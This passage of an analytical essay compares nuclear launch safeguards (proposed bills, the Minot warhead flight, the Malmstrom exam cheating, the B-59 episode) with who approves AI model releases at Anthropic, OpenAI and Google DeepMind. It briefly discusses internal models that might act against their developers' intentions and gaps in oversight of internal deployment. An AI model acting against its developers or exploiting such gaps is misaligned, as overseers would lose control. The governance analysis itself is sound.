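|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress | A declared war that expressly authorizes the nuclear strike | A confirmed nuclear strike on the United States or its allies |
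| Peters | Secretary of defense | That the decision is valid and legal | A declared war, a nuclear attack on the United States or a listed ally, or an incoming missile |
| Betts and Waxman | Secretary of defense and attorney general, or people they designate | That the order is valid (secretary) and legal (attorney general) | Enemy attack |

Of the three proposals, only Markey and Lieu's would have the second approver judge whether a nuclear strike is a good idea. The other two would have officials certify that the order was valid and legal. Those officials might use that power to delay an order they thought unwise, but a disastrous order could still go through if it was legal.

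A still weaker bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8902* (2022), would have required the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. It would not have given Congress any power to block the order.

The bills also treat warnings of an attack differently. The Markey–Lieu bill, as quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed that there "has been" a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Read literally, this would stop the president from responding to missiles that had not yet landed. It would also make retaliation depend on two officials whom the attack might have killed. The Peters bill avoids both problems by exempting a response to an incoming missile, but the president could still launch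 because of a false alarm.

### The objections and the replies

Knight-Boyle thinks the bills could slow a response when speed matters. Even with an exception for attacks, officials would have to agree on whether it applied, and a dispute could confuse the people carrying out the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that cases needing an immediate decision are rare, and that there would usually be time to involve several people. This is convincing when a president is considering a first strike, because the United States chooses when to act, but less so when warning systems show a single missile that may or may not carry a nuclear warhead.

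The legal objection is harder to assess. Markey and Lieu argue that using nuclear weapons first is "an obvious act of war", and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. But the Constitution also makes the president commander in chief, and Knight-Boyle sees serious constitutional problems in limiting how a president uses the armed forces once a war has begun. Because Congress controls federal spending, the bill tries to avoid these problems by denying money for an unauthorized first strike.

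The Congressional Research Service describes sole authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, which suggests that Congress has little room to limit it. Knight-Boyle traces it largely to policy and tradition, which Congress could change more easily. She still doubts that a law giving someone else a veto would survive. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* says it is unresolved whether Congress can limit the power.

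Knight-Boyle also objects that the secretary of defense owes the job to the president. An approver appointed by an AI company's chief executive would have the same problem. The president also appoints the attorney general, so the Betts–Waxman proposal adds a second opinion but little independence. A president can also get around appointees who refuse. In October 1973, Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening.

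Even an approver who usually agreed with the president could make a difference. Betts and Waxman argue that depending on officers to disobey without clear legal backing is unreliable and bad for constitutional government. If the law required a certificate, an officer who received an order without one would have a simple legal reason to stop. Sirota similarly argues that the Markey–Lieu bill would help military leaders reject a first strike that Congress had not authorized.

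A vice president would be more independent than a cabinet member, because voters elect the vice president and the president can't dismiss them. Still, many vice presidents owe their place on the ticket to the president. Giving the vice president this role would partly answer Knight-Boyle's complaint that unelected officials should not have a veto over an elected president, but it would not answer the constitutional objection.

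The two approvers might also disagree, or one might be dead or unreachable. Knight-Boyle warns that the United States could then be unable to respond to an attack. This is a strong objection to requiring two approvals for every nuclear order, but a much weaker one to requiring them only for first use, because a deadlock would then keep the United States from starting a nuclear war. Naming several deputies would make it easier to find an approver, but would also let a president keep asking until one agreed.

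These proposals do little about a president who has minutes to respond to a false warning, except perhaps the Markey–Lieu bill if read literally. Giving the president more time might help more than adding another person. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that a president can already wait for an attack to land and retaliate with the forces that survive. Under another proposal, the president could decide during the attack but order the military to delay the launch until a set time.

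William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina would go further and take land-based missiles off high alert. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to stay on and often fail to restart. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. Her case is persuasive for retaliation during an attack, but most of her practical objections are weaker when the president is considering a first strike and has time to consult. Dumbacher also thinks the rules for retaliation are unlikely to be reformed, but that limits on a first strike may be possible.

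### Congress and the Iran war

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in late February 2026, made the argument more urgent. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported on 1 November that more than 200 organisations had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack. The Markey–Lieu and Peters bills had not become law by then, and Dumbacher had found that few members of Congress supported such bills.

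Congress did vote repeatedly on the war itself. In June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to withdraw American forces. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both chambers had done so under the 1973 law meant to limit presidents' power to wage war. Trump ignored the resolution, according to *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* (Murray). The Senate rejected similar measures by 50 votes to 49 in September and by 51 to 48 in November.

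The resolutions did not mention a separate rule for nuclear weapons, but Trump's response shows how hard it can be for Congress to enforce a veto. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* explains that administrations of both parties have called this way of ordering a withdrawal unconstitutional. Such a resolution also lacks the force of an ordinary law. The Markey–Lieu bill would have that force if it passed, but Congress would hold no launch code or key. Its veto would still depend on military officers refusing to carry out an illegal order.

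Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led their efforts to restrict the war, told reporters the party was considering using government funding bills to stop it. The Markey–Lieu bill also relies on Congress's control of money, but its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

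## How the rules were circumvented and what they achieved

No public record shows anyone detonating a nuclear weapon without authority, but people have bypassed the rules meant to prevent it many times, mostly for ordinary reasons. One general wanted to be sure he could retaliate, a command wanted its missiles to launch quickly, ground crews wanted to save time, and young officers wanted high marks in an exam.

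### Two generals and a bomb store

In 1950 an American atomic attack required two organisations to cooperate. The Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, had custody of the bombs, and Strategic Air Command had the aircraft to carry them. Only the president was supposed to bring the two together.

General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, worried that a surprise attack could destroy Washington and leave nobody to release the atomic bombs. In 1950 he reportedly reached an understanding with General Robert Montague, who commanded Sandia Base in New Mexico, a centre of the military's work on the bombs. If an attack destroyed the government, LeMay would take the bombs and Montague would not stop him.

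The evidence for the arrangement is thin and comes largely from LeMay, who described it to Air Force historians more than thirty years later and said he had never needed it. He may have remembered a vague conversation as a firm agreement.

If LeMay's memory was right, dividing custody gave much less protection than Truman thought. It could work only if the people guarding the bombs were more reluctant to use them than the people flying the aircraft. But Montague was a general too and had as much cause as LeMay to fear a surprise attack.

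No public account describes anyone discovering the understanding and forbidding it. The understanding became mostly unnecessary later in the 1950s, when the armed forces took custody of most weapons and President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use them. A coded lock would have been a better barrier than a second general, as long as neither man held the code, but American bombers had no coded systems until about 1977.

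### Were the missile locks set to zeros?

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, alleged that until 1977 the people whom the coded locks on Minuteman missiles were meant to restrain already had the code, so the locks gave no protection. By his account, the Air Force set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about obstacles to a quick launch than about an unauthorized launch. Blair wrote the essay after talking to Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as defense secretary in the 1960s.

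The claim reached a wide audience in 2013. The Air Force denied it in answer to a question from the House Armed Services Committee, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also said that crews must first unlock a missile and then send launch commands from two centres, using codes that the centres do not store. Blair replied that this description was accurate only from 1977, and that the Air Force had let Congress believe it also applied to the earlier 1970s.

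The Minuteman manuals support his account. Blair found no mention of an unlock code until the March 1978 edition, which includes an instruction to insert one before launch. According to Strategic Air Command's official history, as he quotes it, the change was meant to eliminate each centre's "independent launch capability". This implies that crews had previously been able to launch without a code from outside.

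Blair's account calls for some caution, because he founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons and the public case rests heavily on documents he selected. The Air Force might also mean that the zeros were a blank setting rather than a code. Its denial would then be literally true, but it would concede the more important point that crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a student paper that accepts Blair's story, points out that eight digits match no published category of permissive action link. This is a weak objection, because the Minuteman system was separate from the locks inside warheads. On the evidence now public, Blair is probably right that crews could unlock the missiles themselves, whatever the zeros meant.

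Launching an unlocked missile still required two officers in each of two centres to turn their keys. But Blair also says that crews had long broken the two-person rule by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force ignored this. If so, the lock and the two-person rule were both weak at the same time.

The remedy, a code from outside, came from a plan to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, so each officer would be on duty more often, and it allowed naps to compensate. National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, a history of the missile sites in South Dakota, says crews moved to single 24-hour shifts in July 1977. It does not mention codes, but the date is consistent with this account. By 1988 crews had to dial a 16-digit code that they did not hold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers*.

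### Six warheads that nobody noticed

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and should have removed the nuclear warheads from all 12, but six still had them.

The missiles travel in packages of six, called pylons. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Maintenance staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry date. They recorded the change in the plan for the flight but not in the documents crews used each day. The handlers therefore collected the original pylon, which nobody had prepared.

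None of the checks at Minot caught the mistake, and for about 36 hours nobody knew where six nuclear weapons were. The handlers reached the store at about eight in the morning. The aircraft stood loaded overnight, took off at 8:40 the next day and landed at 11:23. Nobody found the warheads until that evening, when a crew at Barksdale checked the missiles properly.

The two-person rule can't protect a weapon if the people around it think it is something else. Major General Richard Newton presented the Air Force's findings in the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007). Reporters asked several times whether the warheads had been less secure than usual, and he answered that they were always secure. But he also said the Barksdale crew "established appropriate security" after finding them, which suggests the security had not been appropriate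 before.

The Defense Science Board found a decline that had lasted more than a decade, whereas Newton called the flight "an isolated incident" caused by a few inattentive airmen. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking everything in the store before doing anything else, but they had started hitching up the trailer during the check. Staff had once marked harmless missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to sign for bomber weapons by serial number when taking them over, although it kept the rule for the warheads of land-based missiles.

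The Board's explanation is more convincing because its members also questioned crews who had nothing to do with the flight. Many of those crews were confused about the procedures, and some did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it. The Air Force's own investigation, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, blamed the wing's "faulty process and oversight".

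Inspectors had missed the decline too. A readiness inspection sometimes required a wing to prepare only one aircraft, so inspectors could not see how crews behaved on a busy day. Newton tried to reassure reporters by saying that every unit inspected since the incident had received the highest possible rating, but the inspections' limits made those ratings less reassuring.

The crew at Barksdale, a different base, found the warheads because they followed the procedure and looked at every missile. Using someone from another base did not guarantee an independent check, since the navigator who looked at only one of the two pylons before take-off was also from Barksdale.

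The Air Force dismissed the commanders of the Minot bomb wing, its maintenance group and its munitions squadron, along with a group commander at Barksdale. It counted all its nuclear weapons and found no others out of place. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back the signed handovers, storing nuclear weapons separately, and requiring the wing commander to approve every movement outside the storage area. In June 2008 the secretary of the Air Force and its chief of staff resigned over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents. That October the Air Force announced a new command for all its nuclear bombers and missiles.

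### Cheating at Malmstrom

In 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug use found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on the monthly exams that certified them for duty. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, gives a first count of 34 officers. By the end of the investigations, the Air Force had decertified 92.

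Each member of a launch crew is supposed to notice the other's mistakes and report misconduct. An officer who copied answers may not know the procedures well enough to notice a mistake, and one who kept quiet about the cheating had already failed to report misconduct. Nobody accused these officers of planning an unauthorized launch, which would be far more serious than cheating.

Pairing officers also gives less protection when cheating spreads through a group. If one officer in a hundred cheated, each acting alone, random pairing would put two cheats together in about one crew in 10,000. If half the officers at a base belonged to the same cheating ring, both officers would be members in a quarter of the crews. Air Force leaders concluded that commanders had made perfect scores the route to promotion, which gave everyone at the base the same reason to cheat. They removed nine officers from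 command at Malmstrom and made the exams pass or fail. Screening officers would have been a weaker remedy because the pressure to cheat came from the job.

### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

The best-known argument for an extra approver comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line around Cuba and dropped small depth charges to signal that it should surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had to decide what to do in extreme heat and with failing equipment. The National Security Archive (2012) has documented these conditions from both Soviet and American sources.

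In the popular version of the story, Savitsky believed war had begun and ordered the crew to fire. The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* says that a launch needed the unanimous approval of the submarine's officers and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. If this is accurate, his refusal may have prevented a nuclear war.

The accounts of people who were on board are less clear-cut. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, gave his in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He remembered the captain, Savitsky, shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov mentions neither a vote nor a refusal in this passage.

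Arkhipov spoke publicly about the episode only once, at a Moscow conference. In that talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he placed the danger at a different moment, after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low overhead, firing their guns and dazzling the men on the bridge with searchlights. A captain could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and fired back. The National Security Archive (2022), which published the talk in English, reads it as implicit confirmation that Savitsky came close to firing and that Arkhipov helped him avoid doing so.

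| Account | When the danger arose | What stopped the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Popular version | Under water, during the depth charges | Arkhipov's refusal under a rule of unanimity |
| Orlov | Under water, before surfacing | Consultation with Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Arkhipov | On the surface, under searchlights and gunfire | The captain did not act on his first impression, apparently with Arkhipov's help |

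Both men spoke decades after the event, and each may have misremembered or simplified it. Savitsky may even have twice come close to firing. The evidence that he had a senior colleague beside him and did not fire is much stronger than the evidence for a formal veto. The phrase that made Arkhipov famous, "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", came from Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, who introduced it as "the sound bite", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

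The case is still valuable because Arkhipov, unlike an American missile crew, knew enough to judge whether firing made sense. He knew roughly as much about the situation as the captain did, and his position as chief of staff of the submarine's brigade made him hard to ignore. But he shared the captain's heat, danger and isolation, so his judgment was less independent than a distant headquarters' would have been. The protection also depended on the chief of staff happening to be aboard that submarine.

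People also remember B-59 because it ended well. There is no list of crises in which a second officer urged a hesitant captain to act more aggressively, so nobody can say how often an extra adviser makes a commander more cautious.

### What eighty years without an unauthorized detonation can show

The safeguards were meant to prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, and none is publicly known in about 80 years. A simple calculation gives the highest yearly risk that fits this record. Suppose the chance of an unauthorized detonation is *p* in every year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

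*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 80 years it gives 3/80, or nearly 4 per cent a year. The table uses the exact formula.

| Assumed yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a detonation | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99% |
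| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |

The clean record makes a yearly risk of 10 per cent very hard to believe. But a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which most people would consider intolerable, would have produced the same record nearly half the time. The record alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a system that dangerous from one a hundred times safer.

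Counting individual shifts instead of years does not lower the limit on yearly risk, even though missile crews have completed millions of shifts. If 100 launch crews were on duty every day for 60 years, they would complete about 2.2 million crew-days. If none of them made an unauthorized launch, the rule of three would limit the risk to about 1.4 in a million per crew-day. There are 36,500 crew-days in a year, so the yearly limit would be 5 per cent, the same as the 3/60 obtained by counting years.

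The present safeguards have also been in place for much less than 80 years. Land-based missiles have needed codes from outside since about 1977, and a 49-year record gives a limit of about 6 per cent. American missile submarines began using their coded safe in 1997, so their limit is about 10 per cent. These are upper limits, and they are high because the clean records are short. The actual risk could be far lower.

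It is also hard to know how much credit the rules deserve. Presumably, very few people with access to nuclear weapons have wanted to use one without orders, and screening removed some of those. There were no coded locks for roughly the first 16 years of nuclear weapons, and no unauthorized detonations in that time. But the early American arsenal was tiny, with 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and until 1957, as Elliott explains, many bombs were harmless until someone inserted a separate capsule of nuclear material. British submarine crews, who can fire without a code from shore, have never made an unauthorized launch either. That may mean that discipline and mutual checking are the main safeguards, or just that a rare event is unlikely with so few submarines.

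### Near-misses and design studies

Near-misses provide more evidence than launches that never happened. Elliott counts dozens of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In January 1966, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Clean-up crews shipped 1,400 tons of soil to the United States.

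Such accidents test the safety devices inside a weapon. They give limited reason for confidence, because even 36 accidents without a nuclear explosion would be compatible with a risk of 8 per cent per accident. In one accident, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

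Accidents reveal little about whether the two-person rule or a launch vote would stop someone who meant to do harm. Reports of broken rules are more relevant. Blair cites an Air Force list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear-weapon incidents between 2009 and 2013, or about 300 a year. But the list mixes equipment failures with security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them deliberate. A high number could also mean that units reported honestly. A more useful figure would be how often a second safeguard caught the error after the first had failed, but no public source gives it.

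Design studies can find dangers before anyone encounters them in practice. In a fault-tree analysis, engineers start with the event they want to prevent and work back through every combination of failures that could cause it. According to Stevens, the weapons programme began using the method in the mid-1960s. In the 1980s, analysts also studied deliberate unauthorized launch of the Pershing II missile and other Army weapons. Modern warheads benefit from this way of thinking, as two mechanical barriers usually block the arming signal, and engineers build them differently so that one fault is unlikely to open both.

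The analysis sometimes showed a thin margin of safety. A 1962 crew manual quoted by Blair warned that one alarm meant a Minuteman missile had met about half the conditions for launch. One more error or malfunction could then start the countdown. The crew could prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile.

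Design studies can mislead because people don't always behave as the design assumes. In 2007, an analyst working from Minot's written procedures would have counted several checks that crews had stopped making.

### How optimists and pessimists read the record

Optimists emphasise that several barriers would have to fail together. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, points to "virtually uncrackable" encryption and to the launch votes that crews must send after unlocking a missile. On this view, Minot was a serious embarrassment, but a routine check eventually worked. This case comes mostly from organisations that operate the weapons and have an interest in making it. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants to change the system, broadly agrees that several barriers would have to fail together.

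Pessimists think the clean record is due in large part to luck. In *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) treats firm presidential control over the weapons as part of an official story meant for the public, and accuses the Air Force of using secrecy to hide past weaknesses. Sagan's argument that extra safeguards can make people careless also supports their view, and the Minot incident fits it well.

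Optimists and pessimists largely agree about what happened but disagree about how close it came to disaster. The optimists have the better case on lone offenders. A technician or launch officer acting alone faces a witness, a second key, another crew and a code held elsewhere, and there is no public evidence that anyone has got past all four. The pessimists have the better case when everyone shares a motive or a mistaken belief, as at Minot and Malmstrom, where the people who were supposed to check one another had the same reason not to.

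## Who approves an AI release inside a company

A company that has trained a frontier model mostly decides for itself whether to release it, under a safety policy it also wrote. The people who approve this have to decide whether releasing the model is right, which is not part of a nuclear launch crew's job.

An approver's power depends on whether a release needs their consent, whether anyone can overrule them, who can dismiss them, and whether the approval rule covers internal deployment. Their title is a poor guide to these facts. An adviser whose objections the chief executive may ignore has no veto, and even an executive with a veto may hesitate to use it against someone who can dismiss them. If the rule covers only releases to customers, the company can use a dangerous model in its own research without anyone's approval.

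### Anthropic's executives

The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in July. Every three to six months, staff experts write a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with plans to develop or deploy models.

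The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision. For example, Anthropic might concede that a model could help criminals but argue that it adds little danger because a rival's model already helps them as much. Requiring more approval in these cases is sensible because an executive who wants to release a model can usually find a rival to cite.

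*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes this exception as covering decisions based partly on marginal risk. The July text is narrower, because a marginal-risk argument that plays only a minor role in a decision needs no extra approval. Under that text, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

That officer has the unusually broad job of approving decisions, proposing changes to the policy, and receiving reports that the company has broken it. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't protect the officer from being dismissed for refusing a release.

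Anthropic's employees provide another check. The company promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. These employees are witnesses, like the second person present during routine work on a nuclear weapon. They can raise an alarm but cannot hold up a release.

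The policy is weaker on internal deployment. Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report only if it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. Models that do large-scale research without human involvement always meet this test. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It reviews the decision to deploy in the next Risk Report, by which time staff may have relied on the model for months.

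Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft legislation, complained that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### The trust behind Anthropic's board

The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so, which could easily take longer than releasing a model.

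According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats in early October, but one of the four was vacant, so the trust's directors did not have a majority of votes. The other three seats belonged to Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, and a director chosen by investors. If the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, the chief executive could have broken the tie.

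The trustees are more independent than an approver whom the chief executive appoints. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. The trustees also have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders each held more than 240 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so they have a great deal to gain from a successful product. These differing interests make collusion less likely, as they do between a bank and its safe-deposit customer.

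But shareholders can overrule the trust. Anthropic designed it so that a large enough majority of them could change its rules without the trustees' consent, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The company presented this as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly, and the required majority was to grow over time. However, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public, so the details are hard to check.

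The planned share sale would give the founders more influence over any such vote. A company they control, Founder LLC, would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder still at Anthropic would have one vote on how Founder LLC casts those votes. If it decides by simple majority, four of the seven founders could direct the full 50.1 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left.

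Mowshowitz also sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The same might be true of the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be very good at questioning executives, but they would need others to tell them whether a test of a model was sound.

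### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI separates advice from the decision. Under the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. When OpenAI (2026) published a further document on legal requirements in May, it still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

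OpenAI says the advisers review one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. They then assess the remaining risk and advise the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. But they have no veto, and OpenAI did not identify them when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the advisers were independent of the teams whose products they reviewed.

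OpenAI can also reorganise the staff who gather the evidence. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes concern that this would weaken oversight. The effect depends on whether the people doing the work can still report bad news to senior leaders. Spreading safety work among product teams could give it more influence, or it could leave nobody whose main job is to object.

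OpenAI's board committee is the strongest check. In September 2024 the journalist Jay Peters reported that it would have the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Chief executive Sam Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Launches don't require the committee's consent, so to delay one it must notice a problem and act before the model is released.

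OpenAI's directors are also under an unusual legal obligation to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this rule in 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important concession they obtained. Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but it mainly limits directors' reasons, so a director who believed that OpenAI's leading position served the mission could still vote for a risky release.

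A board may also find it hard to use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive if employees are unwilling to work for anyone else. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

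### Google DeepMind's review bodies

Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the argument adequate. The company extended this approach to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

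This is a real requirement for consent, and it is in some ways clearer than Anthropic's on internal deployment. But the people who give consent work for Google, which has no body like Anthropic's trust that can replace the directors above them.

The table applies the four tests to each company's approvers. Where a published policy does not settle a point, the answer is based on how companies normally work.

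| Approver | Must they consent? | Who can overrule them? | Who can dismiss them? | Does the rule cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The board | The board; probably the chief executive in the officer's case | Partly, and the published analysis may come later |
| Anthropic: board | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | The trust, by replacing directors | The trust for most seats, shareholders for the rest | Only for models in a Risk Report |
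| Anthropic: trust | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | A large majority of shareholders | Other trustees, by not re-electing them | Only for models in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | No | The leadership | The leadership | Yes, at the highest risk level |
| OpenAI: leadership | Yes | The board | The board | Yes, at the highest risk level |
| OpenAI: board committee | No, but it can delay a launch | Probably the full board | The nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors | It oversees the leadership's decisions |
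| Google DeepMind: governance bodies | Yes, at a critical capability level | Probably Google's top management | Google | Yes, for some models |

Nobody in the table has a veto that covers every release and cannot be overruled. The people who must consent to every release are executives, and those with more independence usually must intervene to stop one.

### How Microsoft bypassed a joint safety board

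OpenAI and Microsoft once had an arrangement closer to dual-key control. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and built products on its models, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Neither company's managers could dismiss the other's representatives, which gave the board a kind of independence that an internal committee lacks.

In June 2024, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported an allegation that Microsoft had ignored the joint board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that the joint board had not approved the tests.

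Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The tests were small and no serious harm from them is publicly known, so they are better evidence about the approval rule than about the danger of GPT-4.

The board failed for much the same reason as American custody of the Jupiter missiles. Its approval was required, but Microsoft already had the model and the servers to run it, so nothing physically stopped a product team from going ahead without asking. The team may have defied the rule, or it may not have thought a small test counted as a deployment. The second explanation is quite plausible, which is a reason to define "deployment" before anyone is in a hurry.

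### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule that looked much more like a lock. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing.

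Version 3.0 removed that unconditional promise on 24 February, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, so the people the pledge was meant to restrain had proposed removing it. The board approves amendments after consulting the trust, which meant the trustees could object but their consent wasn't necessary.

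Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. A developer's promise to pause on its own does make less sense if the danger comes from the whole industry.

Under the new policy, Anthropic makes a narrower promise. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It is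 therefore bound to wait mainly when waiting is least likely to hurt its competitive position, and its own executives judge how far ahead it is.

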